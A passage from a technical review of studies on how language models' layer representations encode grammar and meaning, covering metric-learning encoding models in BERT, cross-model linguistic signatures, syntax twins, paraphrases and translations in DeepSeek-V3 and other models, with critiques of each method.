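| Verb after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Reflexive pronoun ("himself") | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary pronoun ("him") | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

Most of each score comes from the verb or pronoun itself, which all three references contain, so the informative quantity is how far the score rises above the random noun's score. For verbs after a prepositional phrase, this difference is 0.084 for the subject and 0.038 for the other noun.

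Position does not explain the subject's advantage in the verb sentences, where the subject is always the first noun. In the pronoun sentences, the correct noun had the larger effect whether it came first or second. For example, in "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the pronoun refers to the second noun, and replacing "himself" with "him" makes it refer to the first.

Lepori and McCoy also compared BERT's vector for the whole sentence with references for single words. In sentences with a subject and an object, the verb scored 0.301, the object 0.185 and the subject 0.113. This fits dependency grammar, which treats the main verb as the head of the sentence. But each position had only ten possible words, so the verb could also have scored higher because the ten verbs happened to differ a lot in meaning.

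All the differences in the table were statistically significant. However, the 100 samples come from one set of generated sentences with a small vocabulary, so the test shows only that the result is stable for those sentences. It may not hold for other words.

### Learning the weights

Lepori and McCoy fixed the proportions of verb and noun in advance, and they expected a poor overall fit for that reason. Metric-learning encoding models estimate such proportions from the layer. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, describe the method, which extends the regression on voice and event to any number of features:

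1. For each pair of sentences, make a list $\Delta_{ij}$ with a 1 for every feature in which they differ and a 0 for every feature in which they match.
2. Define the squared distance between the sentences as $\Delta_{ij}^\top W \Delta_{ij}$, where $W$ is a table of weights. $W$ must be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no squared distance is negative.
3. Choose the $W$ that best reproduces the layer's squared distances:
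$$\min_W \sum_{i<j}\left(\Delta_{ij}^\top W\Delta_{ij} - \lVert a_i - a_j\rVert^2\right)^2 + \kappa\lVert W\rVert^2,$$
where the penalty $\kappa$ discourages large weights.
4. Shuffle one feature's values and measure how much worse the model predicts the distances. This drop is the feature's importance.

The diagonal of $W$ contains one weight per feature. Without a penalty, the weights for layer X are 16 for voice and 4 for event. If all the other entries are 0, as Jalouzot and colleagues assumed for BERT, the method is an ordinary regression whose weights can't be negative.

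The off-diagonal entries allow for interactions between features. Suppose we add a third coordinate to X that is 1 for the active dog and passive nurse sentences and −1 for the other two. The squared distance becomes 20 for pairs that differ only in voice and 8 for pairs that differ only in event, but it remains 20 for pairs that differ in both. Separate weights of 20 and 8 would predict 28 for pairs that differ in both. An interaction weight of −4, which counts twice, brings this down to 20.

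Importance exaggerates differences in distance. If each point of X stood for many sentences, voice would explain 94% of the variance in squared distances and event 6%, even though voice separates the sentences only twice as far as event does. The explained variance grows with the square of a feature's weight, and the weight is itself a squared distance, so the explained variance grows with the fourth power of distance. A thousandfold rise in importance can therefore reflect a separation only about 5.6 times as large relative to the rest of the cloud.

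### Relative clauses in BERT

Jalouzot and colleagues generated 7,680 sentences with relative clauses and described each sentence with 14 features. The relative clause modifies either the main subject, which puts it in the middle of the sentence, or the main object, which puts it at the end. In either position, "who" can be the subject or the object of the relative clause.

| Attachment site | "Who" is the subject of the clause | "Who" is the object of the clause |
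|---|---|---|
| Subject of the sentence | The woman who sees the girl likes the queen | The woman who the girl sees likes the queen |
| Object of the sentence | The woman sees the girl who likes the queen | The woman likes the girl who the queen sees |

The other features include the number and frequency of the nouns. The design keeps correlations between features low, so estimates of each feature's importance are more reliable than they would be on ordinary text.

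They fitted a model to each layer of the 12-layer BERT, again using the vector of the token at the start of the sentence. Subject number was important at every layer. Attachment site had almost no importance in the early layers, rose about a thousandfold around layer 5 and peaked in the middle layers. At layer 7, the sentences formed nested clusters, separated first by subject number, then by attachment site and finally by verb.

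A probe could not have revealed this change. In a 2025 summary of the work, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues report that linear classifiers decode the main features almost perfectly from every layer. Attachment site could therefore be decoded from the first layer, but it didn't yet contribute much to the distance between sentences.

The researchers also used 522 short sentences, such as "He smiles" and "Who smiles?". The difference between questions and statements was the most important feature in all layers. The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and the person of the subject ("I" or "he") became significant only from layer 7. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each feature stayed nearly constant across layers, so the changes with depth come from training. The four main features had the same order in 25 other copies of BERT with different random seeds.

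### Linguistic signatures of 43 models

In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) call the list of importances for one layer its linguistic signature. If two layers have similar signatures, each feature has similar importance in both. In the running example, the weights are 16 for voice and 4 for event in X, and 4 for voice and 16 for event in Y. These weights alone would show why X and Y have a CKA of only 0.47.

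The study covers 43 models from 10 families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They include transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. The researchers used a 12-feature version of the relative-clause sentences and took the vector at the final full stop of each sentence. They allowed interactions between features and chose $W$ to maximise the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances.

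On held-out sentences, this correlation was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle. In many models, attachment site and the type of relative clause were also most important in the middle layers. So the 12 features describe the middle layers fairly well but leave most of the arrangement elsewhere unexplained.

The position of the full stop creates a possible confound, because the word before it is a noun in three of the four sentence types and a verb in the fourth ("who the queen sees"). The last words differ in category in half of the pairs with different attachment sites, but in only a quarter of the pairs with the same site. The same proportions hold for clause type. If the vector of the full stop depends on the word before it, both structural features will gain some importance even if the model does not analyse clauses. Adding the category of the last word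 to the list of features would test this. The problem is less likely with BERT, because its vectors come from the start of the sentence.

To compare whole models, the researchers aligned the sequences of signatures with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another, so models with different numbers of layers can be matched. They then predicted the distances between models from the models' properties. Release date was the most important predictor, followed by model family. Size, depth and the amount of training data mattered less, and architecture type contributed little.

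This is some evidence against the idea that scale alone makes models alike, but the sample contains only ten families, and release date is a proxy for many changes in design and data. The researchers also left out one Pythia model because its signatures were degenerate and inconsistent with those of neighbouring Pythia models. They suspect a corrupted file, but leaving the model out makes families look more uniform.

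In many families, the signatures of the last layers were again close to those of the first. The researchers suggest this is because models have to convert their internal vectors back into words. A simpler explanation is that the features predict distances poorly in both the first and last layers. When the features together predict a layer's distances with a correlation of only 0.2, shuffling any one of them can't lower the correlation by much. All the importances are then small, so the signatures are close together whatever the layers contain.

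### Features the model does not use

Jalouzot and colleagues argue that large distances indicate computational importance, because later layers can easily confuse nearby vectors, while distant vectors can have very different effects. This is plausible if later layers respond to all directions about equally, but their weights can favour some directions over others. For example, a later layer that uses only the first coordinate of X would depend on the event and be unaffected by the voice, even though voice explains nearly all of the geometry.

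A feature can also matter to the model without affecting the distances much. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* acknowledges that a small, local mechanism could compute a feature perfectly even if the feature has little importance in the layer as a whole. The near-zero importance of attachment site in BERT's first layers therefore doesn't rule out that later layers use information about it from those first layers.

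Fitting more features improves the description of the distances, but only an intervention on the vectors can show whether the model uses grammatical voice.

### Semantic geometry that fades during training

Throughout training, *Structure Before Collapse* compared the last layer of its toy-language models with the semantic table and with the rival table, which depends only on the output labels.

The simplest of its three languages has two colours and four shapes. Each of the 800 inputs combines a unique number with a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". In the semantic table, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2).

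The labels don't encode any resemblance between a red circle and a red square. Yet early in training, the last layer of small transformers closely matched the semantic table, with correlations near 1 for some models. The match then weakened, and by the end of 10,000 epochs the larger models had moved towards spacing all labels about equally far apart. Both the early match and the later shift were stronger in larger models, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the early match.

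The two tables are correlated, at about 0.71 in this language, because inputs with the same label share both attributes. A layer that had collapsed completely would therefore still score about 0.71 against the semantic table, and a researcher who used only that table could mistake it for a layer organised by meaning. The researchers checked for this by repeating the comparison without same-label pairs, and the early semantic structure remained.

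A similar rise and decline appeared in a language with a simple word order, where the subject and verb together determine the class of the object. The third language has nested phrases, and the tree, rather than a fixed position, determines which word the next one depends on. The semantic match peaked later in this language, and narrow models kept more of it to the end.

A simplified model suggests why inputs are arranged by meaning first. It represents an input as the sum of its word vectors, scaled to unit length. "Dark red" and "light red" lead to the same set of labels, so early training steps change their vectors in similar ways and bring together inputs that share a colour. The researchers prove that the first training step favours the semantic arrangement under certain starting conditions, and that the best solution depends only on the labels.

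It is uncertain whether the semantic phase also fades in real language models. The toy models were trained on the same inputs thousands of times, while language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. The main results also come from the last layer. The arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, and semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers after it had weakened in the last one.

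## Sentences matched in syntax or in meaning

Matched sentences avoid a step that building a reference geometry requires, which is turning a description of grammar or meaning into a table of distances. The researcher pairs two sets of sentences one to one, so that the sentences in each pair share one property but differ in most other ways. The researcher then compares the two clouds these sets form in the same layer. Repeating the comparison at every layer gives a layer profile for that property.

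Matched sentences usually share more than the intended property. For example, two sentences with the same syntax also tend to have the same length and to have articles and prepositions in the same positions.

### Syntax twins, paraphrases and translations

Acevedo and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to generate templates, which are sequences of six to ten parts of speech, and to write varied sentences for each. The researchers removed templates that had unnatural sentences or fewer than five sentences, which left 2,098 originals in 96 templates. Gemini and ChatGPT then wrote a syntax twin for each original. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

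ChatGPT also paraphrased each original in English, following instructions to change the sentence structure. Several models translated the originals into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and a proficient speaker of each language checked at least 50 translations.

A template only approximates syntax, because sentences with the same parts of speech in the same order can differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the phrase "with a spoon" modifies "ate", whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" modifies "twist". The experiment can therefore detect differences between structures only where the parts of speech differ too. However, the researchers checked samples from every template and found that most templates corresponded to a single structure in practice.

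They ran the sentences through DeepSeek-V3 and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, which are roughly 50 to 100 times smaller.

### Two layer profiles

The profiles use the symmetric similarity based on information imbalance, where 0 means the clouds are unrelated. With concatenated tokens, the similarity between originals and syntax twins stays above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 and changes little with depth. The two smaller models have very similar profiles.

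The similarity between originals and paraphrases starts low, peaks in the central layers and drops clearly only at the last layer. The curve for originals and translations has the same shape, with slightly higher values. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) suggest that the early layers still reflect the different words and structures of the two sentences, and that the model has combined them into a shared meaning by the middle layers.

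Shared vocabulary probably does not explain the peak, because it should matter most in the early layers, where similarity is lowest. But part of the rise may come from the pooling, since the vectors for the paraphrase comparison cover only the last three tokens of each sentence. For "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", these are roughly "observe the rules" and "followed with care", which have no word in common. The two vectors can reflect the same event only after attention has moved information from the rest of the sentence into those tokens. The rise could therefore reflect when this information arrives as well as when the model computes the sentence's meaning. The researchers got essentially the same results with six tokens, on the sentences that were long enough, so the shape of the curve does not depend on using exactly three.

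Gemma3-12b is an exception to the pattern of a central peak. Its paraphrase similarity peaks much earlier than in the other two models and then falls to a minimum that they lack.

### How far template membership alone can raise the score

A similarity of 0.7 seems high, but fairly crude groupings can produce it. Suppose that both clouds divide the sentences into the same tight groups and arrange the members of each group at random. In a group of $m$ sentences, a sentence's nearest neighbour in one cloud is a random member of its group in the other, so its average rank there is $m/2$. With $N$ sentences in total, information imbalance multiplies this rank by $2/N$, which gives $m/N$, the group's share of the sample. Averaging over all sentences gives

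$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sum_g p_g^2,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the sentences that belong to group $g$.

With about 22 sentences in each of the 96 templates, the similarity would be 0.99, so template membership alone could nearly saturate the score.

| Grouping shared by both clouds | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 2 equal groups | 0.50 |
| 3 equal groups | 0.67 |
| 5 equal groups | 0.80 |
| 96 equal groups | 0.99 |

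The table also shows that three or four coarse groups would give a value just above 0.7, like those observed. The model's layers place sentences by something twins share, but this could be much less than the full template.

### Could length and function words explain the result?

Sentence length is one candidate. The originals have six to ten words, so there are five possible lengths. If the lengths were equally common and a layer grouped the sentences tightly by length, the similarity would be 0.80 even if the layer held no information about grammar.

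Length probably matters less in the first layers. The concatenated vectors cover the last six tokens of every sentence, and at layer 0 those tokens carry little information about how many words came before them. Function words are a better explanation there. Every sentence with the same template as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has a determiner such as "the" or "a" as its second-to-last word. Concatenation compares tokens position by position, so two sentences with the same determiner in the same position are closer together from layer 0.

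This is possible even though an original and its twin share few words, because the score does not measure the distance between them. A high score requires only that originals from one template resemble each other and that their twins do too, and function words can produce both resemblances.

The positions of function words can reasonably be counted as part of syntax, but they are visible on the surface of the sentence, so a layer can record them without representing which words belong together. The high similarity in the first layers also suggests that much of the score can arise without grammatical analysis by the model.

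The shuffled control in the study of syntax twins can't separate these explanations. Randomly re-pairing the sentences brought the similarity to about 0 at every layer, but it broke the match in template, length and function words all at once. More restricted shuffles would be informative:

| Which sentences exchange partners | What the remaining similarity would measure |
|---|---|
| Sentences of the same length | the contribution of length |
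| Sentences with function words in the same positions | the contribution of surface pattern |
| Sentences with the same template | everything that the template determines |

The last shuffle should leave the score almost unchanged, because twins from the same template are interchangeable. A drop would mean that originals and twins share something more specific than the template, such as a topic that the language model carried over when it wrote the twin.

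### Removing a centroid

Acevedo and colleagues (2026) also tried to isolate syntax and meaning as directions in the cloud. To get a syntax centroid, they averaged the vectors of all the twins that follow an original's template. The twins have unrelated meanings, which should largely cancel in the average and leave what the template contributes. To get a semantic centroid, they averaged the vectors of the original's six translations, which share its meaning but differ in vocabulary and often in word order.

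To remove a centroid $S_i$ from a sentence vector $X_i$, they subtract the part of the vector that points along it:

$$X_i \;\to\; X_i - \frac{X_i\cdot S_i}{\lVert S_i\rVert^2}\,S_i .$$

In layer X from the running example, the two active sentences, (1, 2) and (−1, 2), average to (0, 2), and the two passive ones average to (0, −2). Subtracting the matching average from each sentence leaves (1, 0) for both dog sentences and (−1, 0) for both nurse sentences, so the points now differ only by event. Subtracting each event's average instead leaves only the difference in voice.

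The researchers edit the originals using centroids averaged over the twins, and vice versa. If the centroids came from the cloud being edited, the procedure would subtract parts of a sentence's own neighbours, which could make the effect look stronger than it is.

Subtracting the whole centroid instead of the projection can make a sentence and its paraphrase look misleadingly alike. If their vectors have almost no component along the centroid, the subtraction gives both of them the same new component. The researchers saw this in the early layers when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation.

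Removing the syntax centroid considerably lowered the similarity between originals and twins with either pooling rule. Removing the semantic centroid lowered the similarity between originals and paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Including more than four languages in the semantic centroid made little further difference.

As a control, the researchers removed randomly chosen centroids. This generally did less damage, which is good evidence that the matching centroids carry information specific to the template or the meaning. However, removing the wrong syntax centroids also had a strong effect on concatenated vectors in the middle layers, and the researchers do not explain why.

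A direction shared by all sentence vectors could be the cause. Suppose each vector is the sum of a large shared component $g$, a template component $s_i$ and a remainder $e_i$. The centroid of another template is then about $g + s_j$. Because $g$ dominates both vectors, removing the projection onto that centroid subtracts nearly the whole centroid and leaves about $s_i - s_j + e_i$, which still contains the sentence's own template component and now also contains the other template's. Subtracting the average of all sentence vectors beforehand would prevent this. The researchers describe that step for their probes and for their analysis of vector length, but not for the similarity curves.

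A syntax centroid also retains everything else the template fixes, including sentence length and the positions of function words. The ablation therefore supports the claim that a simple average captures much of what twins share, but it doesn't show which properties they share.

### The asymmetry between syntax and meaning

To test whether syntactic and semantic information can be separated, the researchers removed semantic centroids when comparing originals with twins, and syntax centroids when comparing originals with paraphrases. The first removal lowered similarity only slightly, about as much as removing random semantic centroids did. The second clearly lowered similarity, especially in the central layers, and by more than removing random syntax centroids did.

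Acevedo and colleagues (2026) suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. They consider the asymmetry compatible with the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous module.

Another explanation is that the paraphrase score partly measures syntax. If ChatGPT tends to turn active sentences from one template into passive paraphrases, then both the sentences and their paraphrases will be neighbours because of shared grammar. Removing the syntax centroids would then lower the score without removing any meaning. Shuffling the paraphrases within each template would show how much syntax contributes to the score.

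The two tests also pool tokens differently. The researchers concatenated tokens for the syntactic comparison and averaged them for the semantic one, in each case choosing the method that gave the stronger signal. Part of the asymmetry could come from this choice.

### What happens to the probes

Two further tests measure what a simple readout can recover from the edited vectors. For syntax, a linear classifier predicted each sentence's template. For meaning, the researchers ranked all paraphrases by cosine similarity to a sentence and counted how often the right one was among the top three. The table gives the best result across all layers.

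| Removed from the originals | Template accuracy: DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b | Paraphrase recall: DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Own semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Own syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
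| Random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The first row gives some evidence that the layers encode more than a local surface pattern. The classifier reads only the last three tokens, and different templates can end in the same three parts of speech. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "They were constantly monitored within the system" both end in a preposition, a determiner and a noun. To tell such templates apart, the classifier needs information about earlier words, which the model must have moved into the final tokens.

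Template accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.10, and for Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b it falls to chance, which is about 1% with 96 templates. This drop is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers trained the classifier on unedited twins and did not retrain it. Such a classifier probably recognises a template largely by its centroid's direction, and the edit removes that direction only from the template's own sentences. Each edited sentence therefore loses the evidence for its correct template but keeps the evidence for all the others. A stricter test would remove all 96 centroid directions from every sentence and then train a new classifier.

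Removing the semantic centroid lowers paraphrase recall in DeepSeek-V3 from 0.85 to 0.66. This is still far above the chance level of less than 0.002, so most of the information that identifies a paraphrase remains.

Paraphrase recall rises in all three models when the researchers remove the syntax centroid. The paraphrases differ in structure from their originals by design, so removing the centroid probably removes a difference that made the right paraphrase harder to find. This is evidence against the idea that removing syntax destroys meaning, and it is consistent with the paraphrase similarity being partly syntactic. However, all the values come from single runs, so the rise from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2-7b means little.

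The researchers made these edits to recorded vectors. They did not put the edited vectors back into a running model to see whether its text changed, so the results don't show that a model uses the centroid directions.

### The part that the centroids leave unexplained

To measure how much of a vector the two centroids account for, Acevedo and colleagues (2026) computed the share of its squared length that lies along each. For syntax, the average share is

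$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(X_i\cdot S_i)^2}{\lVert S_i\rVert^2\,\lVert X_i\rVert^2},$$

and the semantic share has the same form. In layer X of the running example, every vector has a squared length of 5, of which voice accounts for 4 and event for 1. The syntactic share is therefore 0.8, the semantic share is 0.2, and nothing is left over.

In DeepSeek-V3, the syntactic and semantic shares together reach at most about 40%, in the central layers. The syntactic share is larger in the early layers and the semantic share in the middle. The centroids are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.1, and the researchers removed the remaining overlap to avoid counting it twice.

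Forty per cent is a large share for two directions, since a random direction in DeepSeek-V3's 7,168 dimensions would account for about 0.01% of the squared length of an evenly spread cloud. At least 60% lies outside those two directions. Some of it may be grammar and meaning specific to one sentence's wording, which averaging removes. Some may be information about the world, or preparation for the next word. The decomposition can't distinguish these possibilities.

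The researchers also followed the two shares through the training of Pythia-6.9b. The syntactic share rose to about half by around checkpoint 512 of 143,000, while the semantic share grew later and mainly in the central layers. Saphra and Lopez found a similar order in their recurrent model, which came to resemble part-of-speech taggers before topic taggers. But because a share is relative, the syntactic share could be large early in training even if the model had learned very little grammar, since a vector may contain little besides the type of word at that stage.

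### Translations in six language pairs

The translation study by Acevedo and colleagues (2025) uses longer, more natural sentences from published novels. It pairs English with Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch and Hungarian, with 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs for each. The results below come from averages of the last 20 tokens.

In DeepSeek-V3, information imbalance from English to each of the other languages is lowest in the central layers. The curves for the five Indo-European languages are almost the same. Hungarian's curve has the same shape but higher values, so English predicts it less well. When the researchers shuffled the Spanish sentences, the imbalance was close to 1 at every layer. The translations still predicted each other better at the last layer than at the first.

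The minimum also appears when both the model and the language differ. Llama3-8b's vectors for English sentences best matched DeepSeek-V3's vectors for Hungarian sentences when both came from central layers.

Novels do not repeat a few dozen templates, so they avoid the grouping that could inflate the twin score, but their sentences may be grouped by novel instead. If sentences from the same novel lie close together in both languages because they share characters, setting and style, this alone lowers the imbalance. With ten novels of equal size and perfect grouping, the imbalance would be 0.1. The ordinary shuffle also breaks this connection between the languages, so only a shuffle within each novel could measure its effect.

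The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3 with Llama3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using English and Italian. Larger models had a lower imbalance, mainly in the inner layers, and their minimum came slightly earlier. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest minimum. The trend within the Llama3 family is better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which also differs in design and training data, but three models are too few to establish how similarity grows with size.

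### English predicts other languages better in late layers

Since information imbalance has a direction, Acevedo and colleagues (2025) could ask whether English predicts its translations better than they predict English. They define the asymmetry as

$$\mathcal{A} = \Delta(\text{English}\to\text{other}) - \Delta(\text{other}\to\text{English}),$$

which is negative where English is the better predictor. It follows much the same course for five languages:

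| Depth | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | The other language predicts slightly better | The other language predicts slightly better |
| About 20% | English predicts slightly better | No such gap |
| Middle | About equal | About equal |
| Last quarter | English predicts better | English predicts better, except at the last layer |

The researchers link the balance in the middle layers to a representation of meaning that depends little on the language. English dominates the models' training data, which could explain its advantage in the later layers.

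The fixed window of 20 tokens is another possible cause. The sentences have 40 to 80 tokens, so the window covers at most half of each. Tokenizers usually split English into fewer pieces than other languages, so the window covers more of an English sentence than of its translation, and that alone could make the English vector the better predictor. But the window is the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain why the gap closes in the middle layers. Averaging over whole sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

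The researchers tested the role of training data more directly with Qwen3-8b and 12 languages. They compared each language's lowest imbalance from English with its share of web content. The correlation was −0.56 (p = 0.06) for all 12 languages and −0.86 (p = 0.0006) without Chinese. They excluded Chinese because they consider the estimate of its web share unrealistically low and because a Chinese company trained the model. Both reasons are plausible, but the stronger correlation depends on leaving out the one language that didn't fit.

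Relatedness to English is hard to separate from the amount of data. Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish are not Indo-European, and they tend to have higher imbalances. But the study includes only these three and Chinese from outside the Indo-European family, which is too few to determine which factor matters more.

### Minimal contrasts in six models

Baroni and colleagues changed the construction and kept almost all the words. Their most striking contrast replaces one conjunction:

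| Contrast | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | Quinn is rejoicing and Mary is screaming and the driver is faltering | Quinn is rejoicing that Mary is screaming that the driver is faltering |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | The politicians advised the potters that were waiting | The potters that the politicians advised were waiting |
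| Unambiguous and ambiguous attachment | The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold | The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold |

The main experiments on the first contrast use four clauses. In the last pair, only the mother can have given birth in the simpler sentence, but the friend could have in the more complex one. The complex versions were harder to predict, word by word, for all six models.

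For the first two contrasts, the researchers generated 50,000 sentence pairs and computed information imbalance in five batches of 10,000, using the last token's vector. Unlike in the syntax-twin comparison, all the sentences within a cloud have the same structure, so structure can't determine which of them are neighbours. The score measures whether a layer arranges sentences with different words in the same way when their construction changes.

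The imbalance is low in both directions, at most about 0.1 at any layer shown. The researchers compare this with a simulation in which an imbalance of 0.1 corresponded to 90% shared features. The simulated data had independent, normally distributed coordinates and were quite different from these sentences. Every sentence ends in one of 65 verbs, and both sentences in a pair end in the same verb. If a layer grouped the sentences only by their final verb, the imbalance would be about 1/65, or 0.015. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the models treat the two constructions alike.

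The measure ignores translation, so it would also miss the change if replacing "and" with "that" moved every sentence's vector by the same amount. An increase in imbalance means the construction changes sentences in different ways.

Such an increase appears for subordination. Around the mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension, the clouds of subordinated and coordinated sentences begin to move apart in all six models. In five of them, the subordinated sentences also become better predictors of the coordinated ones than the reverse. In the sixth, Qwen-2.5-14B, the clouds diverge equally in both directions.

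Baroni and colleagues attribute this to content. The subordinated sentence states both that Quinn is rejoicing and why, while the coordinated sentence leaves out the reason. Their explanation is sensible, but a cloud that varies in more ways usually predicts a simpler one better than the simpler one predicts it, whatever the extra variation represents. The subordinated cloud has the higher intrinsic dimension from about the same depth onwards, so the two results are not independent evidence.

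Centre-embedding barely separates the clouds. They become only slightly less similar with depth, and each predicts the other about equally well. The researchers take this as a sign that the models represent the meaning the two versions share. Part of the similarity may come from the final verb, which is the same in both versions and has the same subject.

The researchers did not pair the attachment sentences, so there is no similarity result for them. Intrinsic dimension and a layer-removal experiment provide some of the missing information. In that experiment, the researchers removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token.

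| Contrast | Information imbalance | Intrinsic dimension | Removing a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | Rises around the peak, and is asymmetric in five of six models | Higher for subordination from around the peak onwards | Tends to change more predictions for subordination |
| Right-branching and centre-embedding | Low and symmetric | Higher for centre-embedding up to the peak, then equal or reversed | No difference |
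| Unambiguous and ambiguous attachment | Not measured | Slightly higher for ambiguous sentences at most depths | No difference |

Intrinsic dimension separates centre-embedding from right-branching in the early layers, but information imbalance does not. The reversal after the peak, which occurs in four models, may arise because the last token of a right-branching sentence lies inside the relative clause, while the last token of a centre-embedded sentence lies outside it.

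The effect of subordination on intrinsic dimension also depends on how deeply the clauses are nested. It is clear with four clauses, weaker with three, and very small or absent with two. Most subordinate clauses in ordinary text are not nested this deeply, so the effect might be hard to detect there.

In four of the six models, removing a layer near the mid-depth peak changed the predictions for these sentences more than removing nearby layers did. This links the layers near the peak to the models' behaviour, but not yet to grammar in particular. The test counts any change in the predicted next token, including a change from one sensible continuation to another, and the researchers did not match the removed layers by how much each alters the cloud.

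### Which models the studies cover

| Study | Models, with year of release |
|---|---|
| Acevedo and colleagues (2026) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Qwen2-7b (2024), Gemma3-12b (2025), Pythia-6.9b (2023) |
| Acevedo and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Llama3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (2024), Qwen3-8b (2025) |
| Baroni and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Pythia-12B (2023), Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9b, Qwen-2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B (2024) |

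The newest model in the three studies is Qwen3-8b, from April 2025, which appears only in the comparison of 12 languages. The newest model tested on the syntax twins is Gemma3-12b, from March 2025, whose paraphrase profile also differs most from those of the other models. Without results from later models, the studies don't show whether the central peak for meaning is becoming more or less common.
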